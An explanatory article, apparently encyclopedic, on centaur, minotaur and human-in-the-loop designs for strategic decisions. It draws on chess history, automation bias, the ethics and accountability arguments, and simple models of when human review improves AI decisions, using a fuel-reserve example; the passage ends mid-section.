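# Human-in-the-loop and centaur designs for strategic decisions: human judgement, AI analysis and accountability

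## What centaur and human-in-the-loop designs are

In writing about artificial intelligence, a centaur is a pairing of a person, who frames the problem and decides, with an AI system, which contributes analysis. The name comes from the half-human, half-horse creature of Greek myth. It became widely known through chess, where people began playing with computer assistance in the late 1990s, and writers on war, medicine and company strategy later adopted it.

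Several related terms describe other ways of dividing the work. A decision support system is software that informs or recommends but does not act. A human-in-the-loop system takes no action until a person approves it. A human-on-the-loop system acts unless a supervisor steps in. A minotaur reverses the centaur, so that the AI system directs and people carry out or approve. The name comes from the monster with a bull's head on a human body. *Minotaurs Not Centaurs*, by Sparrow and Henschke, applied the image to future warfare in response to the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who had argued for centaurs.

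A strategic decision is a rare, high-stakes choice with contested aims, in which other actors respond and the results come late or cannot be undone. For example, a government may have to decide whether to release its emergency fuel reserves after a storm closes the country's main fuel port and prices start climbing. Ministers may disagree about whether the reserves exist to hold prices down or to keep ambulances running in a worse emergency. Traders and exporting countries will change their behaviour once they hear of a release. Weeks may pass before anyone can tell whether the release helped, and the government cannot recover the fuel once it has been burned.

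In a centaur design, the energy minister sets the question, for example whether to release ten days' supply now or wait for the port to reopen. The AI system forecasts demand, estimates how long the closure will last and lists options, and the minister chooses. In a minotaur design, the AI system frames the issue as a release and sets its size, and officials receive a schedule to sign. The two "loop" terms cover only the last step, permission to act.

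| Design | Who frames the question | Who analyses | Who decides | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | Minister | AI system, with staff | Minister | Minister |
| Minotaur | AI system | AI system | AI system in substance; officials sign or carry out | Officials, if they refuse |
| Human in the loop | Minister or AI system | AI system | The official whose approval the release needs | The same official, by withholding approval |
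| Human on the loop | Officials, when they write the trigger rules | AI system | AI system, within those rules | A supervising official who acts in time |

The categories overlap. A minotaur can have a human in the loop when a ministry official must sign off on a release. That official can block the release but had no part in choosing the question or the options.

### The chess origin

After losing a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, proposed that people and computers play as partners, because each seemed to him strong where the other was weak. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) describes the first trial of this "advanced chess", a 1998 match in León, Spain, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. Each player had a PC running the chess program of his choice and a database of a few million games. The program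 would catch tactical blunders, so the players could concentrate on strategy. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess. With computers they drew 3–3, and Kasparov concluded that the machine had cancelled his advantage in calculation. Six games between two players are thin evidence, and neither player faced a computer playing alone, so the match could not show whether a person with a computer beats a computer alone.

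Freestyle chess was open to everyone, including single players, teams, and computers without human help. (The freestyle world title that Magnus Carlsen won in 2026 is for a different game, in which the starting positions are shuffled.) The best-known freestyle tournament was held on the website Playchess in 2005. Two versions of Hydra, a purpose-built chess supercomputer, entered with 16 and 32 processors. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that both were eliminated in the main section. When four players were left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that the most powerful chess player on the planet was a grandmaster with a computer.

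Four days later, two amateurs from New Hampshire won the Freestyle Chess Tournament. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that they won the final 2.5–1.5 against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and a strong colleague, who also had computers. Steven Cramton, a school sports coach, had a US rating of 1685, and Zackary Stephen, a database administrator, was rated about 1400. Some grandmasters in the field were rated about 1,000 points higher.

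The winners explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They used three ordinary home computers and relied mainly on two commercial engines (programs that search for and score moves), Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. For each move they listed candidates, usually three or fewer, from their own experience or from the moves on which the engines agreed. They divided the candidates between them, analysed them separately, and then compared the promising lines across engines. They also knew how each engine tended to misjudge certain types of position. In the decisive game they rejected a move that almost every engine ranked first and chose another because it forced their opponent to displace his queen.

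Kasparov attributed the result to process. A weak player with a machine and a good way of working with it had beaten a strong computer alone and, more remarkably to him, strong players with machines and a worse way of working. This became the standard argument for centaurs, but it rests on one tournament, and the phrase "weak human" understates the winners' skill. Although weak at unaided chess, they were expert at running chess engines. Stephen had played hundreds of games in Playchess's engine room to test the opening that won the decisive game, and the pair prepared for particular opponents.

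### What stronger engines changed

The human side did less well in later tournaments in the series. A team using Hydra won the second, in April 2006. Vasik Rajlich, an international master playing with his own engine Rybka, came second, and Rybka without any human help came third. Nickel (2006), in *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament*, wrote that the organisers would probably lengthen the games again, from 45 minutes a player to 60, plus a few seconds for each move, so that human participants could play "a more constructive role". In June 2007 a 32-processor machine playing on its own finished first in the qualifying stage of the sixth event, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). It came sixth in the final, which Rajlich won with his wife, also an international master, according to Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*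 (2007).

The broadest comparison is by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he used Stockfish 4, a 2013 engine, to grade 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 and about as many by computers alone. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by the share of moves that matched Stockfish's choice, but did slightly worse than the computers when ranked by average error size. The error comparison is less reliable because many of the computer games that did best on it allowed more thinking time than the freestyle events. Still, even in the format's best years, the teams' lead depended on the measure used.

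How much a person could add to a chess program also depended on the time available. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), listed the remaining human contributions, all of which take time: cutting off unpromising lines of search, noticing where two programs disagree and making them look deeper, managing the clock, and setting traps in the opening. Cowen wrote that humans had for some time added nothing in games played at thirty or sixty seconds a game. Some players thought the human contribution had also vanished at ninety minutes a game, while at a day per move it remained. He was summarising a discussion on a computer-chess forum and said the claims needed more systematic testing. A later retelling by three US Army War College authors, writing for the Modern War Institute, changed the limit to thirty to sixty seconds a *move*, which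 would allow each player up to forty minutes in a forty-move game.

Correspondence chess is the natural place to look for whether humans still contribute anything, because its rules permit engines and give players a long time to move. The world final that began in 2015 gave players 50 days for every ten moves, according to the International Correspondence Chess Federation's event page, *World Championship 29 Final*. Figures from CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, show that 22 of 85 games were draws in the first final, in the early 1950s, compared with 127 of 136 in the 30th, which ended in 2019. *32nd ICCF WC statistics* records 17 decisive games in the 32nd final, which ended in 2022, but one player lost 13 of them.

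Jon Edwards, who won that final, saw few ways left for a human to make a difference. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) wrote that strong events now regularly end without a single win, and that one of his own two wins came from a clerical error. As recently as 2017, he could still win by preparing an opening move whose strength engines missed. After neural-network engines arrived, his main remaining hope was slow manoeuvring in blocked positions where the advantage lies beyond the engine's horizon. He tried this in the final, spent 37 moves forcing a single pawn advance, and drew. The next final was similar. In a forum thread, *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, Uski (2023) counted 55 draws by late November 2023. Nine wins appeared a month later, after one of the players had died.

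These draws do not prove that the human adds nothing, because every finalist uses engines and no engine enters alone, so the finals lack the comparison that would measure a person's contribution. Near-perfect play on both sides would also end in draws, whether the human or the engine was responsible for it. The results do show that a better player or a better process can now do almost nothing to improve the score. *Kasparov on machine intelligence* (Friedel, 2026) reports that by August 2026 engines played at about 3600 on the Elo rating scale, several hundred points above any human. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026), a review of chess research, describes a shift in the human role, in which skill at chess came to matter less and skill at choosing, configuring and tuning engines came to matter more. It argues that on any single move, a person working with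 a far stronger machine has few chances to improve the machine's choice and can easily make it worse.

Chess also leaves out part of a centaur's intended job. The rules fix the aim, so players don't have to frame the problem, and the result is known when the game ends. The minister with a fuel reserve has to say what the reserve is for before a forecast is useful. The decline of the chess centaur therefore applies much more directly to the minister's analysis than to how the minister frames the problem.

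### Three orders of work

Designs that combine human and machine judgement differ in whether the human or the AI judges first. In the most common arrangement, the AI does. For example, the system recommends releasing ten days' supply, and an official accepts, changes or rejects the recommendation. The person who makes this decision is called the reviewer, and changing or rejecting the recommendation is called an override. This arrangement is quick, but the reviewer sees the AI's answer before forming a view.

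When the human goes first, the ministry's staff write down their judgement and reasons, and the system then criticises the draft or searches for what they missed. This takes more staff time, but it leaves a record of what people thought beforehand, so the ministry can later check whether the AI changed anything.

The remaining option is to keep the human and AI judgements separate and combine them afterwards. Staff and the system each estimate how many weeks the port will stay shut without seeing the other's figure, and a fixed rule or a third person combines the two. Averaging works for an estimate of weeks, but for a choice between releasing and holding, someone must decide in advance what happens when the two disagree.

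Real teams mix these orders. Cramton and Stephen took some candidate moves from their own experience and others from the engines, and analysed them in parallel before comparing results.

### Narrower and wider definitions

In all three orders, people contribute their judgement while the decision is being made. In *Effective Generative AI*, Saghafian and Idan (2024) reserve the word "centaur" for systems in which human judgement is built into the model beforehand. They compare ordinary human-in-the-loop methods to a partnership between two firms and the centaur to a merger. Their definition has two conditions. People's input must change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, through a process they call symbiotic learning. The input must also carry intuition, which they understand as unconscious pattern recognition built up by experience. Typing instructions to a chatbot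 probably fails the first condition, because it doesn't change the weights. Training on step-by-step reasoning written by people fails the second, because such reasoning is conscious and explicit. Their leading example of a step towards centaurs is training on people's ratings of a model's answers, a method used for most chatbots.

Their main evidence comes from work with the Mayo Clinic on transplant patients at risk of readmission to hospital. A model that included the experts' intuition did best, followed by the algorithm without it and then the human experts. This result concerns prediction where there are many cases. Saghafian and Idan accept that intuition deserves trust only where experts have met many similar cases and had reliable feedback, and officials in a government that rarely opens its fuel reserve have neither. The pair's definition also doesn't specify who approves the decision,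 so a model could meet both conditions and still release the fuel without human oversight.

Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi (2025), in *Human-artificial interaction in the age of agentic AI*, treat the centaur as a fusion of human and AI, closer to an organism than to a team of separate agents. They add that blurring the line between the two makes accountability harder, and they call for traceable actions and clarity about where control lies.

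Jadad (2026), in *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships*, works with the wider meaning and asks of each particular decision who frames it, who generates and challenges options, who redirects the work, who decides, and who answers for the result. The answers place the decision near one of five landmarks:

- **Pure human.** AI stays out because its presence would damage the decision, as when a chief executive owns the closure of a plant before its workers.
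- **Centaur.** A person frames, directs and keeps final authority, as when a hospital leader uses AI forecasts to allocate beds.
- **Co-equal.** Either side can change the direction of the work, including what counts as evidence. Jadad's example is a researcher and an AI system developing lines of inquiry together over weeks.
- **Minotaur.** AI drives the logic while people supervise and handle exceptions, as when a triage system sets the default order of patients and clinicians keep a limited override.
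- **Pure AI.** People stay out because their involvement would make the result worse, as in high-frequency trading.

Jadad describes the minotaur as AI-dominant "with humans in the loop", so in his usage the phrase does not imply human control. The framework is conceptual, and he does not test whether leaders who use it decide better. Its most useful part concerns gradual drift from centaur to minotaur. A ministry might begin as a centaur, find the system's forecasts reliable, stop commissioning its own, and after some years sign whatever schedule the system produces. This could happen without anyone choosing it, and the minister's title and signature would look the same throughout.

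### Automation bias

Automation bias makes that drift easier. It is the tendency, despite contrary evidence, to follow a machine's advice (an error of commission) or to miss what the machine does not flag (an error of omission).

An official makes an error of commission by acting on wrong advice. For example, the system recommends a release because a faulty sensor shows a supplier's storage tanks running dry. The official has a message from the supplier saying that the tanks are full, but approves the release anyway. In an error of omission, the official fails to act because the system gave no alert. Suppose newspapers report that a strike is about to close a second port, but the system raises no alert because nobody connected it to labour news. The official is used to waiting for alerts and does nothing.

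A rule that reviewers must check each recommendation can catch errors of commission but not errors of omission, because reviewers have nothing to check when the system makes no recommendation. A human on the loop is especially prone to errors of omission, since their whole task is to notice when to step in. Both kinds of error count as automation bias only if contrary evidence was available, so an official who accepts a wrong forecast without access to such evidence has made a mistake but has not shown automation bias.

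## The arguments for keeping human judgement in strategic decisions

A government might ask why it should keep human reviewers if they tend to follow the machine. Writers on strategy, war and ethics give four main reasons: a person may know things the system does not, strategy involves moral choices, someone has to answer for the result, and other people have to carry out the decision. Some of these reasons support designs in which a person makes the decision, while others require only that a person set the aims and take responsibility for the result.

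### Context

1. The facts that settle a strategic decision are often new or appear in no record.
2. Weighing such facts takes practical judgement, which nobody can write down as rules.
3. An AI system has only recorded data and rules to work from.
4. So a person should make the decision.

In the fuel case, an exporting country's ambassador might tell the minister privately that two tankers will sail within days. The conversation would not be in any database, and how much to rely on it depends on what the minister knows about the ambassador.

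In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) defend the second premise. They draw on virtue ethics, a tradition going back to Aristotle in which good conduct depends more on character and trained perception than on following rules. One example is an enemy soldier bathing or enjoying the sunshine. A targeting system may correctly classify the soldier as a lawful target and still miss what would make a human hesitate to shoot. Engineers cannot train the system on every such detail, whereas people can notice something that matters and hesitate even when they were not looking for it.

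Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues the same for close ground combat. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and he considers telling which a problem of judgement that more data and computing power will not solve. His own experience complicates this argument. In August 2009 he was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight, when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. He authorised his men to fire, they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos grants that an AI system that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

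The third premise is the weak one, because a machine may be able to learn a pattern even if nobody can write the rule. Wood and Rebera argue that engineers would probably have coded these human abilities already if anyone could codify them. But they also explain that machine-learning systems form their own models of patterns in data, which no person writes or even needs to understand. Barry and Wilcox, of the US Army War College, make a stronger claim in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. They argue that command requires abductive reasoning, which they describe as "deciding in the face of the unknown and unknowable", and that generative AI cannot reason this way because it learns from existing knowledge. This is a claim about capability, so a better system could refute it, and Barry and Wilcox concede that current tools appear to outperform people in creative functions.

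Defenders of human judgement can argue that people have information an AI system lacks, even if they are no better at analysing it. However capable the system is, it cannot weigh an ambassador's remark to a minister unless someone reports it, and the minister may not realise in advance that it is worth reporting. But Sparrow and Henschke note that an AI system drawing on drones, satellites and intercepted signals may have a far better view than the soldier it advises. The argument therefore favours whichever has the better information, the person or the system, and in a ministry that will differ from one part of the decision to the next.

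### Ethics

1. A strategic decision chooses among values, and no forecast can settle that choice.
2. A being that cannot grasp what people stand to lose should not make such a choice for them.
3. AI systems cannot grasp it.
4. So people should make these choices.

The fuel case illustrates the first premise. Ministers can use a forecast to estimate how many days of ambulance fuel a release would use up, but not to decide how many of those days are worth losing for cheaper petrol.

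On 30 October 2026 the Pope applied this reasoning to state power. Leo XIV (2026) told a meeting organised by the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life that people must never delegate certain decisions (*Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita (30 ottobre 2026)*). He gave non-military examples too, warning that a person whose name goes onto a list of suspects or into a border-control database risks becoming a mere piece of data. His central demand, quoted in English in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026), was for "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight" of every decision that affects human life, freedom or the use of force. He also urged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to take steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons.

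The address both bans delegation and demands oversight. The ban rules out any system that acts without a person's decision, whereas the demand for oversight could allow a human on the loop, provided the supervisor is well informed and able to act. The Pope's encyclical of May 2026 is stricter. As quoted in the US bishops' conference's *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026), it says that moral judgement involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognition of the other as a person, so no one may entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. Read literally, that would cover the fuel release.

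According to Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026), both Pope Leo and his predecessor, Francis, have also argued that handing lethal decisions to algorithms shields politicians and commanders from the moral weight of their own actions. A formal approval step may do little to restore that weight, because an official can work through a checklist and sign without exercising moral judgement. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) points out that oversight is supposed to bring in human discretion, yet people usually frame it as a procedure to follow, much like the algorithm it is meant to check.

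Sparrow and Henschke raise the main objection to the ethical argument when discussing machines that command soldiers. They consider one version based on Kant, who held that we must never treat people merely as tools, and another based on the republican political tradition, which defines freedom as not living under anyone's arbitrary power. They answer both by arguing that human commanders already use soldiers for larger purposes and hold arguably arbitrary power over them, so command by machines does not look very different from command in general. A minister may feel the full weight of a choice and still choose badly, leaving a patient's ambulance without fuel. A flat ban can also harm people with a just cause. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pope's Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times* supports the encyclical but cites Ukraine's use of AI with autonomous weapons as legitimate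 defence against Russian aggression.

The best reply is that citizens have authorised a minister, but not the system, to choose among values on their behalf. They could authorise the system, but then whoever decided its aims would be choosing the values. Sparrow and Henschke themselves still sense that something is wrong with machines sending people to their deaths, because it seems to express the idea that machines are more important than humans. They add that anyone who wants to build policy on this intuition must first clarify and strengthen it.

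### Accountability

1. People who bear the cost of a strategic decision are entitled to an explanation from someone whom they, or an institution acting for them, can punish or remove.
2. An AI system may supply an explanation, but it has no office, reputation or liberty to lose.
3. So a person must own the decision.

Ramos, for example, recalls telling his commander at once that the decision to fire, and the responsibility for it, were his. Leo XIV made a similar point about institutions. He called machines tools and warned that granting them legal personhood could leave injured people facing "a faceless entity". He also asked for independent oversight that would let people examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain remedies for harm.

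One can accept all these arguments and still let the machine decide. Sparrow and Henschke write that when a child is killed in a battle a machine ordered them into, the parents may want to know whom to blame. They expect the law to assign responsibility to a human further up the chain of command. On that view, a minotaur can have an owner who is accountable for it, just as a company is accountable for its products. Including a human in name only can even make matters worse. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that people increasingly use the phrase "human in the loop" to imply a safety that today's deployed decision systems don't have, much as greenwashing exaggerates a product's environmental benefits.

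But the parents gain very little from a name on a form. A minister who neither understood the release schedule nor had the power to change it can tell a parliamentary inquiry only that the system recommended it. Replacing that minister would not fix the problem, because the successor would sign the next schedule on the same terms. Accountability therefore requires that the person who answers had real control over the aims, the limits on the system, or the decision to use it. Wood and Rebera argue that an AI system can take over the functional part of a person's role, but the responsibility attached to the role always passes to other people. It is a separate dispute whether current practice leaves a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which nobody seems to meet the conditions for blame.

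### Coordination

1. A strategy succeeds only if many people make choices that fit together.
2. They will do so only if they agree with the strategy or someone with authority makes them.
3. Where evidence is thin, people agree more readily with a human strategist than with an AI system.
4. So a human should lead on decisions where evidence is thin.

*AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, turns this reasoning into a mathematical model. It builds on the economist Eric van den Steen's definition of strategy as "the smallest set of choices to optimally guide other choices". In the model, three managers each make one of three linked decisions. In the fuel case, they might decide when to release the reserve, which regions to supply first and how to ration sales at the pump. A decision earns revenue if it is correct on its own terms, and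 each pair of decisions earns more if the two fit together. A manager who cares more about the fit will give up the choice that looks best in isolation.

The strategist, human or AI, investigates one decision and recommends a best guess. How much this helps depends on confidence, the strategist's probability that the guess is correct, and agreement, the probability that the manager follows the recommendation. Gans presumes that an AI system gains confidence from statistical patterns, so its confidence rises with the amount and quality of data, while a human gains confidence from experience, intuition and analysis. People win agreement through shared culture, stories and personal rapport, while an AI system wins it through transparent analysis and a visible record of success.

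The strategist can act by control or by influence. Under control, the strategist's choice simply takes effect, so the chance of a correct decision equals the strategist's confidence. Under influence, the strategist only announces a view. If *a* is agreement, *s* the strategist's confidence and *m* the manager's, the chance of a correct decision is

*a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *m*

As agreement approaches 1, this expression approaches *s*, and formal authority adds almost nothing to the chance of being right. Authority is most useful when managers would otherwise ignore good advice. It can also be useful when the strategist knows less than the manager about the decision, because it can stop managers from making conflicting choices.

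Gans illustrates this with a manufacturer that must reorganise its supply chain, where data are plentiful, and decide whether to enter a new market, where data are scarce. In the last column, *V* is the value of getting the decision right on its own and *C* is the value of better coordination.

| Decision and strategist | Agreement | Strategist's confidence | Manager's confidence | What authority adds to influence |
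|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain, AI | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.15*C* + 0.22*V* |
| Supply chain, human | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.30*C* + 0.19*V* |
| New market, AI | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60*C* + 0.46*V* |
| New market, human | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20*C* + 0.32*V* |

(Gans prints 0.16*V* in the last row, but the sum gives 0.32*V*. The conclusion is the same.)

For equal stakes, authority adds more than twice as much to the value of the AI system's advice on the new market as on the supply chain. The AI system therefore needs less formal authority where its analysis is strongest, because managers can see that the analysis is good and follow it voluntarily. The last column uses the manager's own confidence to value advice that the manager follows. The simpler formula above gives much smaller gains, 1.5 percentage points for the supply chain and 6 for the new market, but the new market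 still gains more. Gans suggests that the human may need authority more than the AI system does on the supply chain, but with these numbers that holds only if *C* is more than a fifth of *V*.

Giving an AI system authority also gains little when there is almost no data, because the system's confidence is low. Authority matters most with a moderate amount of data, when the system has found something useful but people are not yet convinced of it. Gans accordingly recommends human strategists with AI advisers where judgement dominates, AI strategists with formal control under human oversight where data are moderate, and AI influence with humans in formal control where data are rich. In his scheme, an AI strategist may start with formal control to make up for low trust, then move to an advisory role as managers come to agree with it, which reverses the usual idea that a system should earn its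 authority gradually.

The middle recommendation is a problem for anyone using the model to defend centaurs, since it gives the AI authority precisely because people don't trust it. Gans also suggests that an AI strategist could explain its reasoning to every regional manager at once, which no chief executive can do, and that rivals might find its commitments more believable because they expect it to stick to its rules.

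The argument depends heavily, though, on the model's assumption that a manager without decision rights always carries out the order. In a real emergency, port operators can delay, regional officials can reinterpret instructions, and fuel companies can go to court, so a strategist with formal authority still needs their agreement. The model's formulas also give no value to accountability, even though Gans cites it as the reason to leave formal control with humans where data are rich. The model does not test the third premise either. Gans calls his picture of analytical machines and intuitive people a caricature that extrapolates from stereotypes, and he chose the numbers in the example for illustration.

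### Centaurs and minotaurs in military writing

Military writers have argued about these issues using three levels of war. At the strategic level, leaders set aims and plan for whole theatres of war. At the operational level, corps and divisions run campaigns, and at the tactical level, units fight.

Barry, Metcalf and Wilcox, whose article for the Modern War Institute introduced the "strategic centaur", expect armies to move towards minotaurs at the tactical level because speed wins tactical fights. They accept that this may be appropriate at both the tactical and operational levels. But they oppose an AI general, whose decisions would raise moral questions that data cannot fully measure. They still want more AI in strategic headquarters, because they fear that commanders without it would fall behind as France's leaders did in 1940. The historian Marc Bloch, who served on a French army staff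 that year, blamed the country's defeat partly on those leaders' inflexible thinking.

In their later article on the "neocentaur", Barry and Wilcox extend human leadership to all three levels. They warn of "minotaur drift", the slide from centaur to minotaur, and would permit that shift below the strategic level only when a leader deliberately chooses it. They see the greatest danger at the operational level, where a tired and understaffed headquarters finds it easier to edit a machine's plan than to write its own. They propose to limit AI there to calculations with definite answers, such as how much time and fuel a brigade needs to reach its objective, and to keep some planners from using tools that generate whole plans. They say the War College has tried the neocentaur model in classrooms and wargames, but they give no figures.

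Sparrow and Henschke judged in 2023 that AI was advancing much faster than robotics, so armies would find it easier to replace the people who choose targets than the people who carry ammunition through mud. In Amazon's warehouses, software already chooses the goods and people fetch them. An infantry squad could come to work the same way if its headsets display threats and suggest plans, and the system's advice could eventually have the force of orders. Sparrow and Henschke think even an AI general is possible in the long run, if simulations become accurate enough for it to learn to wage war the way AI systems have learned to play games.

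Both camps accept that automation bias exists, but Barry and Wilcox think trained leaders can manage it. Sparrow and Henschke conclude that if the human in the loop is unlikely ever to contradict the machine, the team is already a minotaur, and they suspect this is true of two American gun systems that shoot down incoming missiles, rockets and shells. Sparrow and Henschke's claim is easier to test, because it depends on how often reviewers catch a machine's mistakes.

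There is less disagreement about who should make the highest-level decisions. Sparrow and Henschke presume that civilian leaders would set an AI general's objectives, so humans would still frame the war. People disagree more about whether a human should plan the campaign. Barry and Wilcox report that two of their colleagues at the War College, Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, are among those who doubt it. They contend that human intuition will probably limit what militaries can gain from machines.

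### If AI alone were more accurate

The strongest objection to all four arguments is that acting on them could get people killed. Sparrow and Henschke argue that once an AI system performs well enough, soldiers who put their own judgement above its advice endanger themselves and everyone around them. They add that a country fighting for a just cause has strong moral reasons to field the most effective force it can.

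The case for automation is close to decisive in missile defence, where the aim is clear, seconds matter, and testers can measure how often the system hits. Ramos, who opposes autonomous weapons in close combat, accepts that they may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. Wood and Rebera reach a similar position by treating judgement as a resource that fatigue and overload deplete. They imagine a commander who can handle the current threat but would be overwhelmed if the enemy opened a second front. If she has no better way to lighten her load, she may hand the interception of incoming missiles and drones to an autonomous system, because having to approve each interception would make her other decisions worse.

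The challenge is weaker for strategic decisions, because calling a system "more accurate" requires a record of similar cases and agreement on what counts as success. A government that has opened its fuel reserve twice in thirty years has no such record, and its ministers disagree about the aim. Parts of the decision can still have a track record. If the system has predicted port repairs better than the ministry's engineers for years, a minister who overrules its forecast on a hunch may well cause deaths. But its success with repairs is no evidence about whether keeping ambulances running should take priority over holding down petrol prices.

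Even if machines reduce deaths in each battle, they could increase total deaths by making wars more frequent. The encyclical argues that technology that lets people attack without seeing a human face lowers the moral threshold for conflict. Barry, Metcalf and Wilcox worry that faster warfare will tempt leaders to strike first, raising the risk of unintended escalation. Neither source estimates the size of the effect, so this is a reason to count total deaths as well as deaths per battle, but it does not refute the objection.

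Superior AI would affect the four arguments differently. The argument from context would lose most of its force and apply only where a person has information that the system lacks. Coordination depends on trust, which usually lags behind ability, but in Gans's model an AI strategist that proves itself wins agreement and erodes the human's advantage. The ethical argument would weaken if machines came to understand moral weight, though greater accuracy alone would not show that they did, and citizens would still have a claim to choose their own aims. The accountability argument would also survive, because an AI system cannot lose office, however accurate its forecasts. But neither of the last two arguments requires a person to approve every step. An energy minister could satisfy both by setting the purpose of the reserve, limiting what the system may do, and keeping enough knowledge and power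 to stop it.

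## When a human reviewer should add value: the theory

A reviewer with the power to stop a system can block good fuel releases as well as bad ones. Whether review improves decisions depends on how often each happens, and simple algebra shows the point at which review starts to help.

### A simple model of review

Suppose an AI system answers the same yes-or-no question many times, such as whether to release fuel from a regional depot this week. It is right with probability *p*. The reviewer corrects a share *d* of its wrong answers and wrongly overrides a share *f* of its right ones. Correct decisions then consist of the right answers that the reviewer leaves alone and the wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, so accuracy after review is

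*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*d*

Without review, accuracy is *p*. Review therefore helps only if (1 − *p*)*d* is greater than *pf*, meaning that the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce. Rearranged, the condition is

*p* < *d* / (*d* + *f*)

For an imaginary reviewer who catches 40% of the system's errors and wrongly overrides 3% of its right answers (*d* = 0.40, *f* = 0.03), the break-even point is a system accuracy of about 93%.

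| AI accuracy | AI errors per 1,000 answers | Errors corrected | Right answers overridden | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 80 | 24 | 85.6% |
| 93% | 70 | 28 | 28 | 93.0% |
| 95% | 50 | 20 | 28.5 | 94.15% |
| 99% | 10 | 4 | 29.7 | 96.43% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but a better system leaves fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to overturn by mistake. The model also overstates the value of review because it has only two possible answers, so rejecting the wrong one always gives the right one. A minister choosing between releasing, holding and rationing, however, can replace one mistake with another.

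Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a related result for cases where the person forms a judgement before seeing the AI's. If the AI is more accurate than the person, and the person never rejects an answer they both reached, the pair is more accurate than either alone only when the person's correct overrides outnumber the wrong ones. Their counts from clinical studies show why the share of errors caught is not enough to judge a reviewer. In one study, 12 radiologists reading knee scans corrected 66% of a simulated AI system's errors but overrode 20% of its right answers, and accuracy fell from 80% for the AI alone to 77%. In another, 21 endoscopists corrected 42% of a real tool's errors but overrode 5.5% of its right answers, and accuracy rose from 73% for the AI alone to 80%.

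### Unequal costs

A measure of accuracy weights every mistake equally, but a government may fear one kind much more than the other. If missing a bad recommendation does *k* times as much harm as blocking a good one, review is worthwhile when *k*(1 − *p*)*d* exceeds *pf*.

Suppose *k* is 10 and the AI is 95% accurate. Over 1,000 recommendations, the imaginary reviewer catches 20 bad ones and wrongly blocks 28.5 good ones. Accuracy still falls, but the reviewer is now clearly worth having, because catching 20 bad recommendations prevents as much loss as avoiding 200 wrongful blocks. The break-even AI accuracy rises from 93% to 99.3%.

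The ratio can also work against the reviewer. A needless release uses fuel that can't be recovered, which suggests a high *k*. But if ambulances are already running out of fuel, blocking a good release may be ten times worse than approving a bad one, and the break-even point drops to 57%. The value of *k* depends on what the reserve is for, so a forecast can't supply it.

Costs should also change how readily the reviewer intervenes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses oversight using signal detection theory, the standard account of how people distinguish signals from noise. In that theory, *d* corresponds to the hit rate and *f* to the false-alarm rate. Both rise when a reviewer acts on slighter suspicion, because the reviewer catches more errors but also spoils more right answers.

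*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formula for the best threshold for overriding the AI. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy, and let *k* be how many times as bad it is to accept a wrong answer as to override a right one. Ignoring any separate reward for correct decisions, the reviewer should override only when the evidence is at least *p* / (1 − *p*) × 1/*k* times as likely to appear if the AI is wrong as if it is right. For a 95% accurate system, the threshold is 19 when the two mistakes are equally bad and 1.9 when accepting a wrong answer is 10 times as bad.

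If the strength of the evidence follows the usual bell curves, the imaginary reviewer could do better at both settings without becoming more perceptive. With equal costs, the best policy is to catch only 16% of errors and override 0.4% of right answers, which raises accuracy to 95.4%. With *k* at 10, the reviewer should catch 66% of errors and accept overriding 11% of right answers. A reviewer who lowers accuracy may therefore have useful knowledge but override answers on too little evidence.

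### Errors that people and AI share

A reviewer can reliably catch an error only by knowing or noticing something that the system missed. If the ministry's staff and the AI system both rely on the port authority's repair bulletin and it is wrong, they will probably make the same mistake. Their agreement may even make the minister more confident.

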